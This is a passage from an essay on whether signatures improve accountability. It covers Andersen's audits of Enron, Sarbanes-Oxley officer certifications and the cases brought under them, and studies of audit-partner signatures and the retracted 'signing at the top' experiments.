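Andersen gave Enron's accounts a favourable opinion every year. It charged $80,000 for reviewing Chewco in 1997. Its chief executive later testified that the firm knew $11.4 million had come from a large financial institution and accepted it as equity, but did not know about the $6.6 million cash deposit. Andersen's files showed that it did know JEDI had paid Chewco $16.6 million, the source of the deposit. Powers and colleagues could not determine whether a proper check of that payment would have revealed the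 deposit. An Andersen spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron* called their conclusions "extremely self-serving" and maintained that Enron had withheld vital information.

Once Enron showed Andersen the documents in 2001, Andersen agreed that Chewco had failed the test. This supports Andersen's claim that it hadn't seen them before, but doesn't show that it had looked hard enough.

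Andersen cannot make the same defence for the Raptors because, like the engineer at the Florida bridge, it was judging work that it had helped to design. Its accountants advised on the Raptors from their creation to their closure, for about $1.3 million. Andersen earned $5.7 million in all for work on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its ordinary audit fees. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work.

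Some partners at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had serious doubts. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, one of the firm's technical experts, called a proposed partnership run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, "terrible from a business point of view" and asked why any sane director would approve it. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, replied that he agreed. He had told Fastow that Andersen would accept the plan only if Enron's chief executive, general counsel and board approved it.

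The directors took Andersen's involvement as a sign that the deals were sound. Several said they had expected its review to protect the company, and the finance committee's minutes list that review as a factor in approving LJM2. Andersen, in turn, treated the board's approval as a safeguard against a bad idea.

Andersen gave the directors some warning in February 1999, when it told the audit committee that several of Enron's accounting practices were high-risk. Duncan wrote in his notes for the meeting that many "push limits", and a colleague confirmed through his lawyer that Duncan had told the committee this. The committee's chairman did not recall hearing those words. But Andersen didn't recommend any change, and the directors didn't ask for a second opinion.

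Two years later, on 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and how much of Enron's income came from his partnerships, and decided to keep Enron. A week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had found no material weaknesses and would give a favourable opinion on the company's internal controls. There is no evidence that he mentioned the partners' concerns.

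Andersen's technical experts could not stop the audit team. Carl Bass, who belonged to the group that auditors consulted on difficult questions, had objected to some of the accounting for Fastow's partnerships. In March 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from its work on the company. In a December 2000 memo, the Houston team wrote that it had consulted two partners in Chicago about a temporary fix for the Raptors, giving the impression that they had agreed. An amended version from October 2001, when Enron's problems were becoming public, recorded that the two partners had said the fix was not permissible.

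### The shredding and the trial

That autumn, Andersen officials told employees to follow the firm's document-retention policy. According to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, the firm knew that an SEC investigation was imminent, and the policy required employees to destroy papers that the SEC would want. Employees shredded large quantities of Enron documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and by the end of August it had surrendered its accounting licences.

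The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction three years later. Chief Justice Rehnquist (2005), in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, wrote for the Court that the trial judge had not properly told the jury that it could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. A passage reproduced in *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) calls it "striking how little culpability the instructions required". The NACDL, a defence lawyers' association, had argued that the whole case depended on one in-house lawyer's edits to one memo, which its *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States* describes as edits any reasonable person would consider permissible.

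Hasnas points out in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* that the reversal came too late to revive the firm. The reversal also settled nothing about the audits, because the charge concerned the destruction of documents. The jury never had to decide whether Andersen had honestly believed its opinions on Enron's accounts. The punishment fell on thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron, and no one had to show what a proper audit would have found.

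### Why so many approvals failed

Fraud is part of the explanation. Fastow pleaded guilty and received a six-year prison sentence, Causey also pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Skilling in 2006. Fastow misled the directors about how profitable LJM2 was. He told them in May 2000 to expect a yearly return of about 18%, but in October he told his own investors to expect 51%.

But fraud doesn't explain everything. Enron had little apparent reason to break the 3% rule on purpose, since a few million dollars of real outside money could have kept hundreds of millions of debt off its books. Haste is a plausible explanation, and so is Kopper's self-interest. He and Dodson eventually received about $10.5 million for their $125,000 investment, although McMahon had suggested paying them $1 million. Fraud also doesn't explain why honest people didn't question the facts they were given.

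Enron's directors mostly lacked time and curiosity, and there is little sign that they were unable to understand the accounts. The chairman of the audit committee was a former accounting professor, and another member was a chartered accountant. The Raptors were extremely complicated, but a director didn't need to follow every step to ask why Enron wanted a hedge that didn't transfer risk.

Andersen's lack of independence matters more. Its partners shared doubts with each other but not with Enron, and the firm removed an expert Enron disliked. Enron also paid its directors about $350,000 each in 2000, more than twice the average for large companies, and some had other financial ties to the company. However, the investigators found no evidence that any director had a stake in the partnerships. More independence would probably have changed Andersen's advice on the Raptors, but it alone would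 not have revealed the Barclays letter to an auditor.

The largest single cause of the failures was that people relied on other people's approvals. Suppose four people must approve a deal, and each has an even chance of spotting a serious flaw if they examine it. If all four examine the deal independently, the flaw gets through one time in 16. If one person examines it and the other three check only that someone has signed, the file still has four signatures, but the flaw gets through half the time.

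Relying on someone else's approval is often sensible. Directors can't redo an audit, and state laws let them rely on experts they reasonably trust. But people at Enron rarely found out what the earlier signature covered. If Causey had written beside his name that he had checked only for other signatures, the directors would have known that someone still needed to examine the deals.

All these approvals predate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, so they do not show whether its safeguards work. Besides creating the PCAOB and requiring the officers' certificates, the act banned audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditors. It also widened the law against destroying documents to cover investigations that have not yet begun.

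## What do chief executives certify, and what does a false certificate cost?

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the SEC to write rules for officers' certificates, and the SEC's Rule 13a-14 requires every chief executive and chief financial officer to sign the same text. Under the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), officers may not change the wording, even in ways that seem inconsequential, or have someone else sign for them under a power of attorney.

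### The certificate, clause by clause

The present form dates mostly from the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). It has five numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What the officer states | Limited to what the officer knows? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have reviewed this report | No |
| 2 | It contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission | Yes |
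| 3 | The accounts and other financial information fairly present the company's condition, results and cash flows | Yes |
| 4 | The other certifying officer and I are responsible for the company's controls, designed them or had them designed under our supervision, evaluated whether they work, and reported our conclusions and any important changes | No |
| 5 | We have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by others with a significant role in them | No, but it rests on the officers' latest evaluation |

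The certificate doesn't define "reviewed". In 2002 the SEC described the work of certifying as reading each report and thinking critically about it, and estimated that this would add five hours to preparing a foreign company's annual report. Five hours is enough to read a report carefully and question a few people about it, but not to check where the figures came from.

Paragraph 2 covers omissions as well as false statements. A drug company that announces record sales of its main product but doesn't mention that regulators are about to withdraw it may mislead investors, even if everything it writes is true.

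Paragraph 3 of the officers' certificate resembles an audit opinion, but it deliberately doesn't mention the accounting principles that auditors use to judge whether accounts are fair. The SEC said that Congress wanted a broader assurance, which includes choosing suitable accounting policies and adding whatever else investors need for an accurate picture. An officer therefore can't honestly sign if they know that the accounts follow every rule but still hide the company's real condition.

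Paragraphs 2 and 3 both begin "Based on my knowledge", so an officer who doesn't know that a warehouse recorded as holding $90 million of goods holds only $60 million can truthfully sign both. On their own, these paragraphs would give officers an incentive not to check.

### Why the officers answer for the system

A chief executive couldn't personally check everything. Suppose a retailer records 10 million transactions in a quarter. Looking at each for one second would take about 2,800 hours, or 69 forty-hour weeks, and a quarter lasts only 13 weeks. Someone else has to do the checking, so paragraph 4 makes the officers responsible for whether the company has a system for doing it.

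Chief executives answer for two overlapping sets of controls. Internal control over financial reporting covers the accounts. It is meant to ensure, for example, that the company records its transactions and that nobody spends its money without authority. Disclosure controls cover everything the company has to report, including facts that aren't in the accounts yet. If a factory manager learns that the biggest customer is about to leave, disclosure controls should get that news to the chief executive before the next report goes out.

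Under Section 302, the officers certify that they "have designed" the controls, although chief executives rarely design accounting procedures themselves. In 2003 the SEC added the option of having others design them "under our supervision". This sounds like an engineer's responsible charge, but the SEC says much less about what the supervision involves. The officers must take part in evaluating the disclosure controls at the end of every quarter and the internal controls at the end of every year. The yearly evaluation must use a recognised framework, but the SEC declined to require any particular procedure for the disclosure controls and expected each company to develop its own.

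Paragraph 4 makes ignorance much less useful to officers. Those who never evaluated the internal controls sign a false statement, even if they know of no errors and the accounts turn out to be right. But the controls need to give only reasonable assurance, so the whole certificate could still be true if the $90 million figure got through a sensible system that the officers had properly evaluated.

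The design is weak because the people who answer for the controls are also the people best placed to override them. Paragraph 5 partly addresses this by having them report problems to the auditors and the audit committee, including fraud of any size by managers or by anyone with an important role in the controls. A finance manager who fakes $2,000 of expenses makes no real difference to a large company's accounts, but investors have good reason to worry that the same manager might fake other things.

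*Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, the eCFR text of Rule 15d-14, lets newly public companies leave the statements about internal control over financial reporting out of paragraph 4 of the certification until the internal control rules apply to them. Rule 15d-14 is the counterpart of Rule 13a-14 for companies that report under a different section of the securities laws. As of August 2026, the SEC had last amended Rule 15d-14 in 2018.

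### A yearly report on the controls

Section 404 of the Act requires management to publish an assessment of the company's internal controls in each annual report. The company's audit firm must examine and report on that assessment as part of its audit, so investors don't have to rely on management alone.

Congress later removed the auditor's part in this assessment for many companies. According to the U.S. Code, it exempted smaller companies in 2010 and "emerging growth" companies, those that recently went public, in 2012. Their managers still have to assess the controls, but investors rely mostly on the officers' own opinion of a system they are responsible for, and a small or new company may well have weaker controls than a large, old one.

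### Do sub-certificates inform or protect the officers?

Many chief executives ask the managers below them to sign certificates for the parts of the business they run, a practice called sub-certification. Neither section 302 nor the SEC's rule requires it. In *SOX 302 Certifications*, first published in 2007, the corporate lawyer Zito (2020) writes that attorneys, accountants and consultants created sub-certificates, which became more detailed and complex every year.

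Officers can learn something new from a good sub-certificate. Suppose a warehouse manager must state whether anyone counted the stock on the last day of the year. If nobody did, the manager must admit it, refuse to sign or lie in writing, and the first two warn the officers. But the question has to be specific, because a manager who receives four pages of legal language every quarter will probably sign it out of habit, much as Enron's managers signed approval forms with the boxes already ticked.

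Sub-certificates can also protect an officer, whether or not the officer reads them. Prosecutors have to prove that the officer knew the report was false, and a folder of 40 signed forms is useful evidence that nobody raised a problem.

The forms are also less reassuring than they look. If 40 managers each have a 98% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, at least one form will be wrong in about 55% of quarters, so someone still has to test the answers.

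Zito thinks sub-certificates help show that a company has adequate controls, but doubts that officers could escape liability for a false report by pointing to them. The managers who sign them can't violate section 302 themselves, because it applies only to the two top officers. Zito found no SEC case that treated an inaccurate sub-certificate as a violation of section 302.

The closest case involved Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company. In 2007 the SEC accused its senior executives of exploiting a loophole in payments for extraordinarily sick patients under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, and of hiding how much Tenet's profits depended on it. When an industry analyst suggested what was happening, Tenet's shares lost about half their value, or $11.3 billion. Each of the accused executives had signed sub-certificates. Tenet paid $10 million to settle without admitting or denying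 the allegations.

Zito concludes that the certificates and sub-certificates "failed miserably" at Tenet. They did nothing to stop the alleged scheme, but the executives who signed them were the ones the SEC accused of running it. Court cases are also a poor guide to how often sub-certificates work, because there is nothing to sue over if a manager reports a bad figure and the company corrects it before publication.

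### What an officer can lose

| Legal route | Who uses it | What they must show about the officer | What the officer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 906, lower tier | Prosecutors | The officer knew the report was false | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison |
| Section 906, upper tier | Prosecutors | The officer also knew that certifying it was illegal and intended to break the law | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison |
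| Rule 10b-5 | Investors or the SEC | Scienter | Damages or civil penalties |
| Rule 13a-14 | SEC | Unsettled | Civil penalties, and possibly a ban from running public companies |
| Section 304 | SEC | Nothing, but someone's misconduct must have made the company correct its accounts | A year's bonuses and profits from selling its shares |

The criminal penalties apply to a separate certificate under section 906, in which the officers state that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. This certificate doesn't mention the controls. It also omits the words "based on my knowledge", which makes its wording stricter than paragraphs 2 and 3 of the section 302 certificate, though the crime still depends on what the officer knew.

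At first, some companies sent this certificate to the SEC as private correspondence. Since 2003 they have had to attach it to the report, where investors and prosecutors can see it, and keep a signed original or similar proof for five years. The SEC said this would help preserve evidence for a prosecution.

A chief executive who declines to sign a doubtful report delays its publication. Salky and Rosman (2004), in *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?*, wrote that the securities laws punished the delay only by fining the company $100 a day. Investors' reaction to the missing report matters more. The share price may fall the same week, whereas the consequences of signing a false report may come years later or never.

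### United States v. Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a health-care company in Birmingham, Alabama, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Prosecutors alleged that he directed a fraud that overstated the company's earnings by $2.7 billion between 1996 and 2002. According to CBS News, a group of employees who called themselves "the family" met to work out how much fraud they needed each quarter to make HealthSouth appear to meet its forecasts.

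Alabama Public Radio's *Scrushy found not guilty* (2005) reported that fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five finance chiefs who had served under Scrushy. In March 2003, two former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, admitted breaking the certification law, among other crimes. Prosecutors had therefore used section 906 successfully before Scrushy's trial, but only against people who confessed.

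Salky and Rosman describe the three certification counts in Scrushy's first indictment. The first accused him of willfully certifying a false report for the second quarter of 2002. The second accused him of causing his successor as HealthSouth's chief executive and the finance chief to certify a false report for the next quarter. The third accused him of trying, in March 2003, to get the finance chief to certify a false amended version. Only one count was about a certificate Scrushy had signed himself, so an executive evidently can't avoid the charge just by having someone else sign.

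Scrushy asked the court to dismiss these counts. He argued that nobody could distinguish knowingly certifying a false report, which carries up to 10 years in prison, from "willfully" doing so, which carries up to 20. He also argued that the phrase "fairly presents, in all material respects" was too vague for a criminal law. Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected both arguments in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy* (2004). She reasoned that "willfully" had a settled legal meaning and that accountants had long used the "fairly presents" phrase.

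Her ruling also made the prosecutors' job difficult. They had conceded that, for the upper tier, they must prove that Scrushy knew the report was materially false, knew that the law forbade him to certify it, and specifically intended to break that law. Bowdre agreed and said she would require them to prove all three.

At the trial, the defence blamed the finance chiefs, who testified against Scrushy. It claimed that Owens, who had secretly recorded conversations with Scrushy, had led the fraud and hidden it from him for years. The trial lasted five months. In June 2005, after more than 20 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Scrushy of all 36 remaining charges (Accounting Today, *Scrushy Acquitted in HealthSouth Fraud*). He maintained that he "had no knowledge of any fraud at HealthSouth" (American Medical News, 2005).

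Some lawyers blamed the setting for Scrushy's acquittal. John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that a jury in a neutral city, with some members who knew business or finance, would have convicted him quickly. But a judge had also doubted the evidence two years earlier, in the SEC's civil case. A Washington Post article reproduced by the University of Wollongong quotes her as saying that evidence of Scrushy's involvement was "lacking". She found the finance chiefs' testimony unconvincing and the recording "ambivalent at best". Jurors at the criminal trial expressed similar doubts, so their lack of financial experience can't be the whole explanation.

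The verdict is weak evidence against the certification law in particular, because the jury also acquitted Scrushy of ordinary fraud. The prosecutor, Alice Martin, told CNNMoney (2005) that the verdict didn't reflect on the Act. The verdict did show that a signature doesn't prove what the signer knew. Prosecutors had to prove Scrushy's knowledge separately, and their main witnesses had committed the fraud themselves and had reason to shift the blame to him.

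The Act may still have helped to end the fraud at HealthSouth. According to CBS News, lower-level employees balked at continuing it in mid-2002, as the scheme began to unravel amid pressure from the new law. The threat of prison may have affected people who weren't required to sign anything, though one news report isn't enough to tell how much it mattered compared with the company's other problems.

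### What investors must show

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must give the court strong reasons to infer scienter before the case can go ahead. After 2002, many argued that a false certificate was reason enough. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Garfield v. NDC Health* in 2006, and another did the same the next year. As Zito explains, the judges in *Garfield* thought accepting it would turn every accounting mistake at a public company into evidence of fraud.

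Under *Garfield*, investors can still use a false certificate as evidence of severe recklessness if glaring irregularities or other "red flags" gave the officer reason to be suspicious when signing. For example, if the warehouse manager had emailed the finance chief about $30 million of missing stock, investors could use the email and the certificate together.

Another court accepted that, since the Act, it was somewhat more reasonable to infer that an officer who avoids learning about problems is being deliberately reckless. But investors still had to supply facts about what the officer knew or avoided learning, which is hard to do before a lawsuit gives them access to the company's files.

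### SEC v. Jensen

The SEC can sue officers more directly, for breaking Rule 13a-14 itself. The rule requires officers to sign a certificate but doesn't add that the certificate must be true. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that officers can still break the rule by signing a false one. According to JD Supra, the court said that officers need "a sufficient basis" for believing a certificate is accurate before they sign it.

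The majority did not decide what state of mind the officer must have. The concurrence would have required at least recklessness, and the certificate's wording supports that view, because an officer who knows of no error tells the truth by signing paragraphs 2 and 3.

If the SEC always had to prove recklessness, Rule 13a-14 would add little to Rule 10b-5, which already covers reckless officers. The words "sufficient basis" suggest a standard closer to negligence, under which the court would ask whether a reasonable officer would have been satisfied with the checks. Zito went further in 2007, writing that section 302 implied strict liability. Courts could also apply different standards to different paragraphs of the certificate, since the statements about controls aren't limited to what the officer knows.

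The answer matters most for officers who are careless but honest. If the finance chief signed without asking whether anyone had counted the stock, the SEC could probably win under a negligence standard, but under the concurrence's standard it would need evidence like the warehouse manager's email.

### Giving back the bonus

Section 304 requires repayment regardless of what the two officers knew. They must repay any bonus, share awards or other incentive pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts, plus any profits from selling its shares in that period. An officer who received a $1 million salary and a $2 million bonus, and made a $500,000 profit from selling shares, would keep the salary and repay $2.5 million.

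*Jensen* appears to have been the first appeals court ruling on whether the repayment rule applies to officers who did nothing wrong, according to JD Supra. Making them pay is easier to defend than sending them to prison, because a bonus based on false profits is money they probably shouldn't have received. But officers must repay the whole bonus, even if the error increased it only slightly, unless the SEC exempts them. The money goes to the company, so shareholders who sold at a loss before the truth came out get none of it.

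### Certificates without a fraud

The SEC rarely brought a case over a certificate alone in the Act's first five years. Zito reviewed its enforcement actions from that period and found that certification charges accompanied fraud or significant accounting irregularities. At Brocade Communications and Mercury Interactive, for instance, the SEC alleged that executives had backdated share options. Zito describes such certification charges as "piled on" to accusations that could have stood without them.

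The review is old, doesn't give a total number of cases, and can't show how many false certificates the SEC noticed and decided to ignore. But there is a practical reason to expect the same pattern later. The SEC usually has to show that a report was false before it can show that the certificate was, and by then it often has evidence for a more serious charge.

Officers who sign carelessly but happen to be right therefore seem to run little risk of punishment, unlike engineers and auditors who skip the required work. Paragraph 4 would allow a chief executive to be punished for never evaluating the controls, but Zito describes no such case.

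## Do signatures make the work behind them better?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced officers' certificates along with audit inspections, new criminal penalties and a ban on most consulting by auditors. If company accounts improved after 2002, any of these could be the reason. An engineer's seal likewise comes with an exam, a licence and a board that can revoke the licence. To learn what a signature adds by itself, researchers need a case in which little changed except the signing rule.

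Auditing offers the best test cases because several countries began identifying engagement partners who had already been doing the same job under their firm's name.

### Naming the audit partner

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for clues in the accounts. One common measure starts with the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow. For example, a sale counts as profit before the customer pays, and an estimate of bad debts reduces profit before anyone defaults. Researchers use a statistical model to predict how large this difference should be for a company of that kind, and they call the unexplained remainder discretionary accruals. A large remainder may mean that managers chose convenient estimates and the auditors let them, or that the company had an unusual year. The measure is therefore weak evidence about any one company and more useful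 as an average over many.

Britain made engagement partners sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British accounts before and after the change with accounts from the United States and elsewhere in Europe over the same period. In one comparison, with 2,104 observations, British discretionary accruals fell relative to the other group by 4.1% of a company's assets, or $41 million for a company with $1 billion of assets.

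Other measures moved the same way. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016), which contains the PCAOB's case for naming American partners, British companies became less likely to reach a profit threshold that managers might have been aiming for, and auditors issued more qualified opinions. The average audit fee rose from $475,900 to $477,000, or about 0.2%, and the increase was statistically significant after Carcello and Li allowed for differences between clients and auditors. If the signature caused all these changes, the improvements cost clients very little.

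Britain introduced several other audit and reporting rules around 2009, in the middle of a financial crisis, and Carcello and Li acknowledged that they could not rule out those rules as the cause.

The Netherlands, which had no tradition of partners signing, adopted the same European requirement. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared several measures of quality before and after the Dutch change, and compared the Netherlands with Britain. They found no statistically significant improvement, and suggested that Dutch auditors might already have been accountable enough.

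The United States began naming audit partners in January 2017, on a separate form. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared companies whose auditors signed between 31 January and 29 June 2017 with the same companies a year earlier. In that simple comparison, discretionary accruals and the estimated risk of misstatement both fell. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) used a similar before-and-after design and concluded that audit quality and fees had both risen.

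But accounts might have improved that year anyway, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for companies that the rule should not have affected. They searched the websites of 1,500 large and medium-sized companies and found 167 that already made the audit partner's name public through recordings or transcripts of shareholder meetings. If naming makes partners more careful, audits by newly named partners should have improved more than audits at these 167 companies. A second comparison used companies whose auditors had signed in the seven months before the rule began.

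Most of the apparent benefit then disappeared. Eight of nine measures of quality showed no significant difference. The exception was that companies disclosing the partner's name for the first time became quicker to record bad news. Fees rose by about 4% compared with companies that had already disclosed the name, but not compared with those that had reported just before the rule. Accruals may also have improved at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of being sued, but other measures of quality didn't confirm this.

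| Country | What changed | Who served as the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2009 | Partners sign the report in their own names | Companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe | Accruals fell by 4.1% of assets, and other measures improved |
| Netherlands | Partners sign the report in their own names | British companies | No significant change |
| United States, 2017 | A separate form names the partner | Companies whose partners' names were already public, and companies that reported just before the rule | No significant change in eight of nine measures |

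A statistically insignificant result can mean that the study was too small to detect a real effect. In the comparison with companies that had already disclosed the name, the plausible range for accruals ran from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. For the $1 billion retailer, that is between $19 million less and $14 million more. So the American study makes an effect as large as the British one very unlikely, but a smaller benefit that investors would care about is still possible.

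### Why the three countries differ

One explanation is that American partners don't sign in their own names, and the firm can file the form that identifies them up to 35 days after the report. The PCAOB originally wanted a personal signature, and argued in 2009 that "the act of signing itself" would have a psychological effect. Audit firms objected, partly because they feared more lawsuits against partners, and the PCAOB settled for the form. Replacing the signature with a form may have removed most of the effect on partners' behaviour. But Dutch partners did have to sign, and Blay and colleagues found no improvement there either.

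Another explanation is that signing by name adds little where partners are already under pressure. American partners face PCAOB inspections, their own firms' reviews and class actions, which Britain doesn't allow. This could explain all three results if British partners had been under the least pressure. It's hard to test because researchers tend to suggest it after finding no effect, and nobody has an independent measure of how accountable Dutch partners felt.

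The British result may also be wrong. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compares British companies with those in four European markets that had introduced signatures earlier, and finds that discretionary accruals and real earnings management both rose in Britain after the rule. Real earnings management means changing the business itself to alter the profit, for instance by cutting research spending just before the year ends. The article argues that signatures gave companies an appearance of strict auditing while the manipulation continued.

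It is hard to see why a partner's signature would make a company manipulate its accounts more. More likely, British and continental accounts were diverging for other reasons after the crisis, and the answer depends on which countries and years a researcher picks. That undermines the 2025 and 2013 results about equally. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) gives some support to the more favourable view. It finds that more analysts followed British companies after the rule, and that their forecasts became more accurate, compared with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Analysts have no obvious reason to be fooled by a signature, but the study covers the same country in the same turbulent years.

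### Can investors use the names?

Naming partners could also work slowly, by letting investors and boards avoid those with a bad record. PCAOB inspectors had found that audit quality varies among partners of the same firm. In Taiwan, where partners' names have long been public, researchers found that if one of a partner's clients had recently corrected its accounts, the partner's other clients were more likely to have errors in theirs. A study of the first year would miss most of this benefit, because partners had not yet built up a record to consult.

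Investors did not seem very interested at first. Researchers found no significant market reaction when the PCAOB released the forms, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). A partner's record can also mislead, because a firm might give its best partners the riskiest clients, as accounting professor William Kinney pointed out. The partner with the most corrected accounts could then be the one the firm trusts most.

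### Swearing to the accounts in 2002

An SEC order provided a different test a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law. On 27 June 2002, two days after WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of more than 900 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to make a sworn statement about their recent reports. They had to say that, to the best of their knowledge, the reports contained no material falsehood or omission, or explain why they couldn't. Most had until 14 August.

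If investors learned something from these oaths, share prices should have moved. Researchers test this by comparing a share's return on the day with the return they would expect from the market's movement. If the market rises by 1% and a share that normally follows it rises by 1.5%, the unexplained 0.5% is the abnormal return.

*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant effect of certification on share prices. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that shares rose in companies whose officers certified their financial statements. The gap between those shares' buying and selling prices also narrowed, which usually means that traders worry less about dealing with someone better informed. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*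 (2006), by Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied only large banking groups, about 40 of them, and found positive abnormal returns.

Banks may be a special case. Much of a bank's value depends on how many of its loans will go bad, which outsiders can hardly check, so they could learn more from an insider's oath at a bank than at a supermarket chain.

The other disagreement is harder to resolve, partly because investors expected nearly all officers to swear. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if the officers swear and $90 if they refuse, and investors think there is a 97% chance that they will swear. The share already trades at $99.70, so the oath raises it by only 0.3%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. A refusal would be far more informative because the share would fall by almost 10%, but few companies missed the deadline. Officers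 at many companies also swore within days of each other, just as the new Act was taking effect, so news that lifts all their shares at once can look like an effect of the oaths.

Even the favourable studies measure trust rather than the quality of the work. The officers were swearing to reports their companies had already published, so the oath could improve those reports only if preparing to swear it led someone to find and correct a mistake.

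### Signing at the top of a form

Experiments once seemed to support the PCAOB's idea that signing itself changes people. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, argued that people usually sign a form too late, after they have already decided whether to lie, and that signing first would remind them to be honest.

In one laboratory experiment, 101 people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for money. Of those who signed at the top of the form, 37% claimed more than they had earned, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who didn't sign. The same paper described a trial with an American car insurer. Customers who drive more pay more, so they had a reason to report low mileage. Across 13,488 policies, those who signed at the top reported about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Changing where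 people sign costs almost nothing, and several government agencies tried it.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), including all five of the original researchers, tried to repeat the result in *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*. They ran five experiments on the same idea with 4,559 people in total, then repeated the original laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, about 12 times as many as before. Signing at the top had no effect on honesty in any of the six experiments.

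They also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had very different mileages before the trial began, which shouldn't happen if the forms were assigned at random. They published the old data, and in August 2021 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada, reported with a group of anonymous colleagues that it could not be real. Roughly as many customers had apparently driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Real drivers cluster around a typical distance, with a few driving much further. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023 the same bloggers reported signs that someone had also tampered with the data from the experiment with 101 people.

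The retraction removes the best-known evidence that signing a form makes people more honest as they fill it in. It matters much less for engineers and auditors, who know for months that they will have to sign and whose risk is mostly carelessness, not lying about something like their own mileage. Comparing signatures at the top of a form with signatures at the bottom also can't show whether signing is better than not signing.

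### Answering for the process or the result

A larger body of research covers what happens when people expect to justify a decision to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed it in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that accountability sometimes improves thinking, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes it worse, depending on what people have to answer for and to whom.

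According to their review, people are most likely to think carefully and question their own views if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, and the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached the decision than about the result.

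The effect is different when these conditions change. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards that view instead of thinking the question through. People who have already committed to a decision tend to spend their effort defending it. The Florida engineer was in roughly that position when he had to judge whether cracks in the bridge he had designed were dangerous.

Accountability also can't supply knowledge. It helps most with mistakes caused by too little effort, such as overlooking part of the evidence. Someone who never learned the relevant statistical rule won't discover it by worrying about an interview, and may pick whichever answer is easiest to defend. Similarly, in auditing, Cunningham and colleagues cite studies suggesting that pressure makes auditors more cautious and leads them to do more tests, which raises the cost of the audit but doesn't necessarily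 make it more effective.

The effect of accountability also depends on whether people answer for their process or for the outcome. Suppose two auditors each visit 10 of a retailer's 30 shops. One chooses the shops carefully but happens not to pick the three with missing stock. The other picks the 10 nearest the office and happens to include all three. The first auditor followed the better process, but someone who judges only the outcome would reward the second. In experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, people who had to justify their process generally weighed the evidence more evenly. Those who answered only for the outcome were more likely to put more money into a failing project, presumably because only a recovery could vindicate them.

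Later work complicates this. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time, but those who answered for process were better at sharing what they knew. The forecasters received frequent scores they could learn from. An engineer may wait decades to learn whether a building was safe, and most buildings will stand even if nobody checked them, so an engineer can learn much less from outcomes.

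Professional rules hold people accountable for both process and outcome. North Carolina's rule on responsible charge and the PCAOB's inspections mostly concern the process, while section 304 requires executives to repay bonuses because of the outcome. An audit inspection meets nearly all of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, since the partner knows from the start that an informed stranger may read the file and ask how the team reached its conclusions. Almost none of the conditions are met when a manager has to sign a finished document on the last day for a boss who plainly wants it signed.

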